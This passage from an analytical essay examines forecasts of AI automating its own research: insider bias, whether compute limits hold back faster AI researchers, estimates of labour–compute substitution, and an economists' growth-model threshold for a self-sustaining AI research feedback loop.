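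But a company may also have reasons to understate progress, such as avoiding regulation. Anthropic's public statement in August 2026 about how much AI was speeding up its research sounded more modest than its private estimate. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published its research data, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. That doesn't sound like advertising, though a cynic could reply that warning about a dangerous technology also advertises how powerful it is. Financial incentives are a good reason to check insiders' claims, but a forecaster can't use them to work out how many years to add to insiders' timelines.

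Insiders also regularly discuss automated research with one another. This doesn't push forecasts in any particular direction, but it makes a large number of similar opinions less impressive. Suppose everyone's forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Averaging the forecasts of *n* people is then only as accurate as averaging those of

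*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

people whose errors are independent. If ρ is 0.5, a hundred insiders are worth about two independent forecasters, and so are a thousand.

Colleagues may of course agree because they have seen the same good evidence. And academics influence one another too, sometimes towards scepticism.

People may also generalise too much from their own work, which can make their forecasts too early or too late. An engineer who mostly writes code sees AI take over one task after another, and may forget that choosing research directions is a different kind of work. METR's first trial showed that developers can misjudge even their own speed. In the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, researchers seem to have thought their own job unusually hard to automate. They might be right, because people know about difficulties in their own work that outsiders don't see. But the same is true of people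 in other jobs, such as surgeons, whom AI Impacts didn't survey.

### Telling bias from private information

Insiders use new models before the public does and see which experiments worked, which should make their forecasts better. If progress is faster than outsiders realise, an unbiased insider will give earlier dates than an unbiased outsider, so the gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts is not a measure of bias.

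Releasing a model can help show whether insiders and outsiders disagree because insiders have more information or for some other reason. Suppose insiders give an event a 60% chance and outsiders give it 20%, and the company then releases the model insiders had been using. If outsiders move to 50% after trying it, most of the gap probably came from information they lacked. If they stay at 20%, something else explains the gap, such as different incentives or different beliefs about what happens next.

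Outsiders' forecasts have tended to move toward those of insiders. The 13-year shift among published researchers came in a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Erdil's dates have also become earlier. This suggests that insiders' earlier confidence rested partly on real knowledge. But public excitement can also change people's minds, and the forecasters who moved may have moved too far.

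A lack of information can't easily explain why Amodei called his prediction true too early, because he had better access to Anthropic's code records than any outsider. Redwood based its lower estimate partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can sometimes get inside information without having the same reasons to exaggerate it.

Private information also quickly becomes less useful as forecasts reach further ahead. A researcher who has used a model due out next spring has a real advantage in predicting next year's test scores, but that experience helps much less in predicting whether AI will replace researchers by 2040, which depends on obstacles that nobody has met yet.

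### What could make the forecasts better

The most direct way to improve insiders' forecasts is to score them. Redwood would like companies to make predictions about the next 3 to 12 months that can be judged by clear criteria, such as which software tasks AI will be able to do alone or how much it will speed up the company's engineers. It also wants to praise leaders who do this, because criticising every miss would lead them to stop predicting.

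Forecasts seem to be more accurate over short periods. In a survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse, people forecast at the start of 2025 how AI would progress that year. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

But the people who forecast short-run questions well may not be the ones to trust on long-run questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that forecasters get feedback slowly on long-run questions and struggle to find good short-run proxies for them. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. Scoring could therefore show which insiders are reliable about next year without resolving their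 disagreement about 2040.

Anonymity would let employees give forecasts that embarrass their employer or disappoint its investors, but it couldn't correct sincere mistakes. It would also prevent forecasters from building a track record, though an independent organisation could solve this by giving each person a permanent code and keeping the names secret. Comparing the anonymous forecasts with their companies' public statements would give a rough measure of how much marketing affects those statements.

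Forecasters can also start from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before or how fast they usually change. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favored both rules. For AI, predicting no change would have been a terrible rule. Extending the trend is a more sensible starting point, and anyone who expects progress to speed up or slow down sharply should explain why. But past trends can't show what happens once AI does most of the research, because that has never happened.

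Mixed panels combine insiders' knowledge with the habits of people who forecast well. Taking the median of the tournament participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. Medians help when people make different mistakes that partly cancel out. On AI, however, both groups gave low probabilities to the four results that occurred, averaging 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. An equal mix of the two averages would have given about 17%, better than the superforecasters but worse than the experts.

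These remedies don't fix a badly worded question. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which the public's estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how researchers asked. Experts are probably less easily swayed, but their forecasts still differed by 17 years between the two ways of asking about human tasks. A survey could ask each person both versions and point out any contradiction, so that respondents have to decide which answer they believe.

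Organisers could also ask insiders for fewer predictions and more facts, such as how many experiments ran last month, how often agents needed help and how long researchers waited for chips. Superforecasters and economists could then use those facts to make the long-range forecasts. The results would depend less on insiders' beliefs about the future and more on their knowledge of the present. This depends on companies publishing accurate figures. Redwood trusts specific claims in system cards more than leaders' offhand remarks, because companies have more safeguards against errors in official documents.

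## Whether limited computing power holds back faster researchers

Faster researchers speed up AI progress less if they have to wait for chips. How much less depends on whether they can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. Economists have tried to estimate this from companies' spending, while interviewers have asked researchers to imagine having far more labour.

### What companies use their chips for

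AI companies use much more compute to find out what works than to train the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that 9.6% of this went to final training runs. They found shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

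The other 90% at OpenAI paid for generating training data and for training models that OpenAI never released, as well as for experiments in the narrow sense. These are shares of spending, and experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations because chips stand idle more often during them, when jobs fail or researchers are debugging.

Spending on compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

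High spending on experiments doesn't show that extra researchers would be useless. A company might buy many chips because nothing can replace them, or because they have become cheap compared with people. The elasticity of substitution, σ, distinguishes these cases.

### Inferring substitution from prices

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies responded when the price of compute changed relative to wages. They assume that each company chooses the cheapest mix of compute (K) and labour (L) for the research it wants to do. If w is the wage and p is the price of compute, the CES production function then implies

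ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + a constant

When wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by a factor of 2^σ, which is about 1.4 if σ is 0.5, 2 if σ is 1, and 4 if σ is 2.

Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. The headcounts include all employees, because the source doesn't separate researchers from the rest.

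Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the model. In the baseline version, the two inputs are labour and compute. In the other, the effect of compute depends only on how many experiments it can run at close to the size of the company's largest model. As models grow, the same chips can run fewer such experiments.

| Data | σ, baseline version | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
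| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The baseline results mostly suggest that labour can easily replace compute, but the results in the last column suggest that labour can't replace compute at all. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Why the two versions disagree

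Suppose the price of compute halves, wages rise by 50%, and the largest model now needs ten times as much compute to train. Compute has become cheaper relative to people, but an experiment at the size of the largest model now costs five times as much, so it has become more expensive relative to people.

Something like this happened between 2014 and 2024, while companies greatly increased their compute per employee. In the baseline version, companies switched to the input that had become cheaper, which suggests that the two inputs are substitutes. In the other version, experiments had become more expensive and companies kept paying for them, which suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

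The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on everything else as on final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio could change the estimates of σ, but only if the true ratio changed over time.

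The assumption is especially damaging to the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so one of the two inputs never changes. The regression can then test only whether companies hired fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of compute.

Whitfill and Wu describe the results in the last row of the table as qualitatively similar to the others, but a σ of 0.89 would make labour and compute complements. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could easily be 1.

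Later work hasn't settled the matter. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues called the findings inconclusive. A month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) left the effect of limited experimental compute to future research.

A σ below 1 doesn't rule out a large speedup. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, at which unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Lower values of σ put much lower limits on the speedup, so a forecaster needs to know how far below 1 σ is.

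### Whether small experiments are enough

Which of the two versions to choose depends partly on whether researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate.

A reply in the online discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* points out that researchers originally found three of the largest advances, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, with very little compute. Each took about as much as a single high-end chip provides in an hour, roughly a ten-millionth of what a frontier training run uses.

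These examples show that researchers can discover important ideas with little computing power, but not that they could have told at the time which of those ideas would still work in a large model. Other ideas that looked good in small tests presumably failed later, and researchers needed larger experiments to find that out. Small experiments can replace large ones only if researchers can predict what will work in a large model. If AI gets better at such predictions, researchers will make more progress with the same chips.

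### Imagining 900 times as much labour

For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought asked people who run AI experiments whether limited computing power would hold back faster researchers. It interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. Each was asked to imagine that each employee at their company was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills but working 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate chips.

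The interviewers asked how long the company would then take to make several years' worth of normal progress. They also asked how much time researchers could save on the experimental part of a project in various ways:

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× | 1.5–3× |
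| 2 | 1.5–2× | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs | 3.3× |
| 3 | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× | 20× |
| 4 | 2–5× | 2–5× | "massively speeds things up" | 2.5–10× |
| 5 | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× | 3–10× |

Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Even so, the lowest estimate of the speedup was that three years of progress would take two years.

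The researchers disagreed about whether the acceleration would last. Researcher 4 expected three years of progress in about four months but ten years of progress in three or four years, which means that progress after the first four months would be only two or three times as fast as normal. Researcher 1 expected the speedup to grow, from 1.5 times over the first three years' worth of progress to 3 times over thirty years' worth.

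These numbers are very rough. Researcher 5 said that three years of progress would take one year and that ten years would take "1 or 2 years". If ten years of progress took one year, the last seven of those ten would take no time.

### Getting more from the same chips

The interviewees described several ways for abundant labour to save compute. AI workers could watch every experiment constantly and stop it as soon as the result was clear, and they could remove subtle bugs before a run started. One researcher thought the gain from removing bugs would be large if "bugs" included experiments that answer a misguided question. Large runs would benefit less, because teams usually find the bugs in smaller runs first.

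Small experiments often take longer to code than to run, so faster coding would allow many more of them. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

AI workers could also choose better experiments. One researcher suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a company that got better at picking them would gain a lot. Another replied that good researchers already choose well, and that noisy results limit how much anyone could improve. AI workers could also shift to work that needs little compute, such as improving prompts and the software around a model, or fine-tuning many specialised models.

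TasteVal has since provided some evidence for the optimists. On problems with a clear score, the best AI model matched the best human attempt with less than half the experimental compute. A company that could save this much compute in all its research would in effect have more than twice as many chips for experiments. But TasteVal's experiments were small, so they can't show whether AI would save as much on experiments with large models.

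### What the thought experiment leaves out

Forethought recruited all five researchers through its interviewers' professional contacts, and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviewers may also have influenced the answers by saying they were curious about bottlenecks before asking for any estimates. The interviewers suggested most of the ways to save compute, so the table shows how the researchers rated those ideas, not which ones they would have thought of themselves.

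The scenario gives the AI workers their own chips, but a real company has to divide its chips between AI workers and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this share becomes large, more AI labour will mean fewer experiments.

Other omissions make the scenario too pessimistic about compute. Several interviewees said that a company with so much labour would use some of it to get more chips, by earning money or improving chip design. Real AI systems also won't have the same mix of skills as the people they replace, and may be much better at some parts of research and worse at others.

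In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland reverse the thought experiment by imagining a company with the same compute as today's companies but fewer researchers and much less time to think. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make far less progress should also expect a company with a very large number of automated researchers to make far more.

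This is a useful check, but the conclusion doesn't follow if labour and compute are strong complements. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth makes research 5.5 times slower, while multiplying it by ten makes research only 1.8 times faster. If σ is 1, research slows down or speeds up by the same factor, 3.2. Someone could therefore agree that the slow company would do badly and still doubt that the automated one would do very well.

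### From researcher uplift to faster progress

For smaller increases in labour, forecasters often use a Cobb-Douglas formula. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests rough weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute:

speedup of algorithmic progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experimental compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, the second term is 1 and the formula gives the effect of AI assistance alone. Kwa applies the formula to the uplift of 2.83 that he derived from Anthropic's code output, which gives a speedup of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

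The weights are Greenblatt's own judgment. He also considers labour weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and says the choice makes a big difference. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending at frontier companies goes on compute, which suggests a labour weight near the low end of that range.

Budgets are informative about how much compute and labour each contribute to progress, because a company that spends its money well gets the same benefit from its last dollar of compute as from its last dollar of wages. If it spends twice as much on compute as on staff, 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more staff, so the extra compute must also add twice as much progress. That gives weights of two-thirds for compute and one-third for labour. But if a company can't hire enough good researchers at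 any realistic wage, extra labour is worth more than its share of the budget suggests.

The table shows how much the weight matters, using 2.83 and the 1.58 that follows from Rush's more sceptical view of Anthropic's code:

| Weight on labour | Speedup if uplift is 1.58 | Speedup if uplift is 2.83 | Uplift needed to double algorithmic progress | Uplift needed to double all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
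| 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.37 | 10.1 | 21 |
| 0.33 | 1.16 | 1.41 | 8.0 | 16 |
| 0.55 | 1.29 | 1.77 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.70 | 1.38 | 2.07 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The last column differs because better algorithms are only one source of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about a third of progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. With his preferred weights, an uplift of 2.83 makes overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast, rather than 1.77. Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 5.3. Kwa compares his figure of 3.5 with Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling of its overall progress, but on Greenblatt's accounting the figure to compare is 5.3.

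At this level of uplift, lowering the elasticity of substitution (σ) from 1 to 0.5 has a much smaller effect than changing the weight on labour from 0.3 to 0.7. With Greenblatt's weights and σ at 0.5, an uplift of 2.83 would still speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.55. But σ matters a lot for bigger uplifts, because doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would take an uplift of 11 if σ is 0.5, compared with 3.5 if σ is 1.

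Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases in labour of less than about 30-fold, and Forethought's interviews suggest he is right to be cautious. For 900 times as much labour, the formula gives algorithmic progress 42 times as fast and overall AI progress 28 times as fast, but none of the five researchers gave an estimate above 20. One possible reason for the gap is that 30 copies of a person are worth much less than one person working 30 times as fast, because the copies duplicate work and have to coordinate. Counting only the 30-fold increase in speed gives an overall speedup of 4.7, well within the researchers' range.

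In practice, compute won't stay the same either. Kwa notes that it is tripling every year, which by itself would raise research effort about 1.6-fold a year (3^0.45). This growth makes a chip shortage less likely to stop progress altogether, though it isn't part of the speedup from AI assistance.

### Varying labour and compute on purpose

An experiment could show what would have happened with a different mix of people and chips, which companies' past spending can't. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both the labour and the compute that teams receive, and Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials.

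Such trials would be expensive, and doubling a team's labour might reveal little, because very different values of σ predict similar results. Differences in talent and luck between teams could easily hide the gap between those predictions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, which would be cheaper and make much larger increases in labour practical.

A company could also give some teams much less compute. In the CES formula, a team with a tenth of its usual compute makes a tenth of the progress it would make with its usual compute and ten times the labour. If labour and compute have equal weights, the team's progress would fall to 18% of normal if σ is 0.5, 32% if σ is 1, and 43% if σ is 2. These differences would be easier to detect, and the company would save chips. It would have to prevent the teams from borrowing compute or results from their colleagues.

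The cheapest option is the three-part question that Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers. A manager would estimate progress with twice the researchers (*a*), twice the compute (*b*) and twice both (*c*), each as a multiple of current progress, so 1.25 means a quarter more.

Comparing *a* × *b* with *c* shows whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If *a* × *b* equals *c*, σ is 1. If it is smaller than *c*, doubling both inputs achieves more than the separate gains would suggest, so labour and compute are complements. If it is larger, they are substitutes.

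If doubling both inputs exactly doubles progress, the CES formula also gives a value for σ:

*a*^r + *b*^r = 1 + 2^r, where r = (σ−1)/σ

For example, three managers might all expect a quarter more progress from twice the researchers and twice as much from doubling both:

| Twice the researchers (*a*) | Twice the compute (*b*) | Twice both (*c*) | *a* × *b* | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.43 | 2 | 1.79 | 0.5 |
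| 1.25 | 1.60 | 2 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1.68 | 2 | 2.10 | 2 |

The third question is necessary because larger research efforts often duplicate work. Suppose a manager answers 1.25, 1.28 and 1.6. The first two multiply to 1.6, which matches the third, so σ is 1. An economist who instead assumed that doubling both inputs would double progress would compare 1.6 with 2 and wrongly conclude that labour and compute are complements.

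The table also shows that the answers would have to be precise. If a manager says 60% more progress when the truth is 43%, the estimate of σ moves from 0.5 to 1. Few managers could be that accurate about a change they have never seen. They may be better at giving the first answer alone, which determines how much a modest uplift is worth today.

A company could test the managers' judgment by asking them these questions before randomly varying some teams' labour and compute. If their predictions matched the results, forecasters would have more reason to trust the same managers about changes that are too expensive to try, such as giving everyone ten times the compute.

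## Putting researchers' answers into a growth model

Research managers' answers can help show how much AI speeds up progress today. Whether the acceleration can sustain itself also depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find, and on how much more research each better model can do. Cunningham and eight other economists combine these factors in one growth model. They estimate from the figures available in September 2026 that AI doesn't yet contribute enough to its own development to sustain an acceleration, though its contribution seems to be growing.

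### When ideas get harder to find

They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Write A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, which combines human researchers, experimental compute and AI systems doing research. The amount by which efficiency improves in a year is then

improvement = R^λ × A^φ

Here λ is the elasticity of improvement with respect to effort, and φ is its elasticity with respect to what researchers have already achieved. Earlier discoveries can make the next ones easier, which raises φ, or use up the easy ones, which lowers it.

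Progress accelerates when its growth rate rises. Dividing by A gives

growth rate = R^λ × A^(φ−1)

If effort stays the same, the growth rate rises only when φ is above 1. If φ is 0.5, for example, then once efficiency has quadrupled, the same researchers improve it by twice as much each year, but from a base four times as large, so the growth rate has halved.

Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors that put φ well below 1. These industries have needed more and more research effort to keep growing at the same rate. Studies of software and AI algorithms also put φ below 1, so AI progress needs some other source of growing effort to keep accelerating.

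### The three-term condition

AI could be that source, because better algorithms make more capable models, which can do more research. Write C for capability. Let *e* be the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, and *c* the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. If a company adds no people or chips, its research effort grows in proportion to A^(*e*×*c*), and the growth rate is proportional to

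A^(λ×*e*×*c* + φ − 1)

This rises as A rises if the exponent is positive. When φ is below 1, that is the same as saying

λ/(1−φ) × *e* × *c* > 1

The condition has three terms:

- **The return to research, λ/(1−φ).** This is the percentage by which 1% more effort raises algorithmic efficiency in the long run.
- **The response of research effort to capability, *e*.** Researchers' reports about uplift bear on this term.
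- **The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, *c*.**

Their product is the strength of the feedback loop. Above 1, progress keeps accelerating. At exactly 1, progress grows at a constant rate. Below 1, AI still speeds up research, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) independently derived a closely related threshold from a different model. Neither threshold requires AI to do all the research, and full automation wouldn't guarantee an acceleration.

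### Where the 15% and 9% come from

When growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes the first term ln 3/ln 3, or 1. (The natural logarithm, ln, converts a yearly multiple into a continuous growth rate.)

The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI built from many benchmarks. They define C so that each extra ECI point multiplies it by about 2.72. In Epoch AI's data, doubling the training compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, which makes the third term about 6.5. The economists assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

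The condition becomes 1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1, so *e* must exceed 0.15, which means each ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

An example shows why 15% is the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency doubles and the return to research is 1, keeping the same growth rate takes twice as much research effort. The doubling also raises the ECI by 4.5 points. If each point adds about 15% to research effort (strictly 16.6%, with compounding), effort doubles too, which is enough to maintain growth. If each point adds only 9%, effort rises by a factor of 1.48, and growth slows unless the company adds people or chips.

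The 9% comes from the poll in which Anthropic's staff reported a 4x uplift. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave no uplift in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a 4x uplift 16 ECI points later. The average gain per point is (ln 4)/16, or about 9%. They think 4x is very likely too high, so the true gain per point would be even further below the threshold.

Each of these numbers has a weakness:

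| Number | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples every year | A 2024 estimate for the initial training of language models | Leaves out post-training, and other estimates range from 1.5x to 10x |
| Effort triples every year | Staff numbers at frontier companies (2–3x) and the supply of AI chips (about 3.3x) | Counts all employees and all AI chips, and leaves out AI systems doing research |
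| Third term of 6.5 | ECI scores compared with training compute | Assumes that better algorithms are equivalent to more compute at every scale |
| 4x uplift | Poll about Mythos Preview | Staff may have estimated the speed of their tasks rather than their useful output |
| 16 ECI points | Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with Opus 4.8 | The poll was about a different model |

In a note on an earlier release of the paper, published by METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

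### A check that doesn't use self-reports

Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate *e*, using companies' spending. A company can get more AI research done by using a more capable model or by running more copies of its current one. Older studies imply that one extra ECI point is equivalent to running roughly 15 to 30% more copies. If the company spends its research budget well, 1% more copies should raise total effort by 1% times the share of the budget it spends running AI. Multiplying that share by the 15 to 30% gives *e*.

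Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their research budgets goes to running AI, but we can use the formula to calculate the share needed to reach the threshold. If an ECI point is worth 30% more copies, a company would need to spend about half of its research budget on running AI. If a point is worth 15%, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. With a tenth of the budget, *e* would be between 1.5 and 3%, far below the 9% from the poll.

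This is a reason to doubt that the loop is already strong, but the estimate of how many extra copies a better model is worth comes from a 2023 study of much older systems. Today's models can do research that no number of copies of those systems could have done, so a point may now be worth many more copies.

### How far the verdict depends on the inputs

The table below varies the inputs to show how much the conclusion depends on each group's answers, using figures that aren't in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. It includes four estimates of uplift and two rates of algorithmic progress, and keeps the other inputs the same. The 2.83x is Kwa's simple estimate from Anthropic's code output. The discounted row uses Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55, because faster researchers don't add experimental compute.

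| Uplift gained over 16 ECI points | Gain in effort per point | Loop strength if efficiency triples yearly | Loop strength if efficiency grows 10x yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2.83x | 6.5% | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 4x, discounted for compute | 4.8% | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 2x | 4.3% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| **Threshold** | | **15.4% per point** | **7.3% per point** |

Halving the reported uplift from 4x to 2x halves the strength of the loop. Raising algorithmic progress from 3x to 10x, an estimate that Epoch AI's Anson Ho published in 2026, more than doubles it. The result therefore depends as much on economists' estimates as on researchers' answers. Someone who accepts both the 4x and the 10x should conclude that the acceleration already sustains itself.

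But changing only the rate of algorithmic progress would be a mistake. AI Futures Project estimates that the ECI is rising by 15 points a year, which corresponds to tenfold annual growth in effective compute if the third term is 6.5. Tenfold algorithmic progress would account for all of that growth and leave none for training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. To fit both tenfold algorithmic progress and fourfold growth in training compute into 15 points a year, the third term would have to be about 4.1. The threshold would then be about 12%, and a 4x uplift would again fall short.

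The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal AI coding creates a similar problem for the denominator of the first term. If running AI accounts for even 5% of research spending, and that part grew 100-fold while the rest kept tripling yearly, total effort has been growing much faster than the calibration assumes. Combining this faster growth with the old rate of algorithmic progress would lower the return to research to 0.73 and raise the threshold to 21%. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out partly because their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024. A fair comparison needs both growth rates from the same years, which companies haven't published.

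### Whether the average hides a recent rise

The average gain over 16 points can be low even if the latest points add a lot. If uplift had reached only 1.25x halfway through, the first eight points would have added 3% each and the last eight about 15% each. The average over all 16 would still be 9%, even though the loop had almost reached the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the response to capability probably is rising. In their view, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The figures for shorter periods are consistent with this. The table assumes that the ECI rose steadily by 15 points a year:

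| Period and source | Uplift | ECI points | Gain per point | Discounted for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to April 2026, staff polls | 1.25x to 4x | 8.75 | 13% | 7% |
| Late 2025 to second quarter of 2026, code output | 1.58x to 2.83x | 7.5 | 8% | 4% |
| April to October 2026, staff polls | 4x to about 12x | 7.5 | 15% | 8% |

The polls asked different people, and the first covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code. The assumption about the ECI also matters. AI Futures Project thinks Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend for Anthropic's models. Its correction implies that the first period contained about a year of normal progress, which would reduce the 13% to about 7%.

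If the latest poll results are taken literally, the loop is right at the threshold. After the discount for compute, the estimates for all three periods are well below it. A rise since 2025 seems likely, but these figures don't show that the loop has crossed the threshold.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. Rapid progress alone isn't enough to show a strong feedback loop, though. As Burtsev points out, a company can speed up by buying more chips without making its feedback loop stronger.

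The opposite mistake is also possible, because a loop that has just crossed the threshold would at first look like ordinary progress. In Burtsev's model, the time it takes to turn an improvement into a new working model limits how quickly progress can accelerate. If the loop's strength were 1.5 and each cycle took six months, the effect of an initial improvement would take at least ten months to double, however many experiments the company ran.

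### Assumptions behind the condition

Dividing one growth rate by the other gives the exact return to research only if algorithmic progress is steady. If progress was already accelerating when economists measured it, the ratio understates the return, so the true threshold is below 15%. The method therefore becomes less reliable when progress begins to accelerate.

The loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, which may not make it better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call the ability to improve algorithms narrow and the ability to add to economic output broad. AI might become extremely good at tasks that a computer can check, such as making training code run faster, while its ability to run a business improves slowly. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate without the wider economy accelerating similarly. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration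 more likely in the near term, though a system that is very good at improving algorithms might discover a method that gives later models broader abilities.

The ECI distinguishes these cases poorly because it combines many benchmarks into one number. A model could gain a point by improving at tasks that have little to do with AI research, or become much more useful to researchers without gaining a point.

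AI may also speed up only some kinds of algorithmic improvement. Suppose two training processes each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, total efficiency would only double. Progress could meet the condition for a while and then stall, which the authors call a growth spurt.

In a METR test, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one heavily studied problem, so they are stronger evidence that growth spurts can happen than evidence of how long one would last at a frontier company.

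Some algorithmic improvements help only large models. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency in initial training grew 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, capability is limited by whichever is scarcer, good algorithms or the compute to use them. If compute were scarcer, better algorithms from AI researchers wouldn't improve capability until the company bought more chips.

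The authors reply that companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build large models. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work with less compute, and AI could help them look.

The calibration omits the loop in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for the chips and data to make still better ones. Including this loop makes the condition easier to meet, possibly by a lot. AI Futures Project finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points so far. With a third term of 6.5, a company also gains 15 points from ten times the training compute. On these figures, a company that doubled its training compute would double its revenue and could afford to double its compute again. The loop would have a strength of about 1 even if algorithms never improved, so any help from AI research would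 push the total above the threshold.

That is a reason to study the revenue loop, but weak evidence that the loop is so strong. Revenue has also grown because more people have heard of AI and because companies have used more chips to serve customers. The project itself expects revenue growth to slow. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, rather than customers, pay for most of the companies' spending, and that the loop is slower than one running through software alone. Political opposition could slow it further. Developers cancelled at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local protests.

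Companies also learn from one another. In Burtsev's model, two companies could each have a loop of strength 0.7, too weak to sustain an acceleration alone. If each also gained 0.4 from the other's improvements, their combined strength would be 1.1, enough to sustain one. An estimate based on one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

### The AI Futures Project's model

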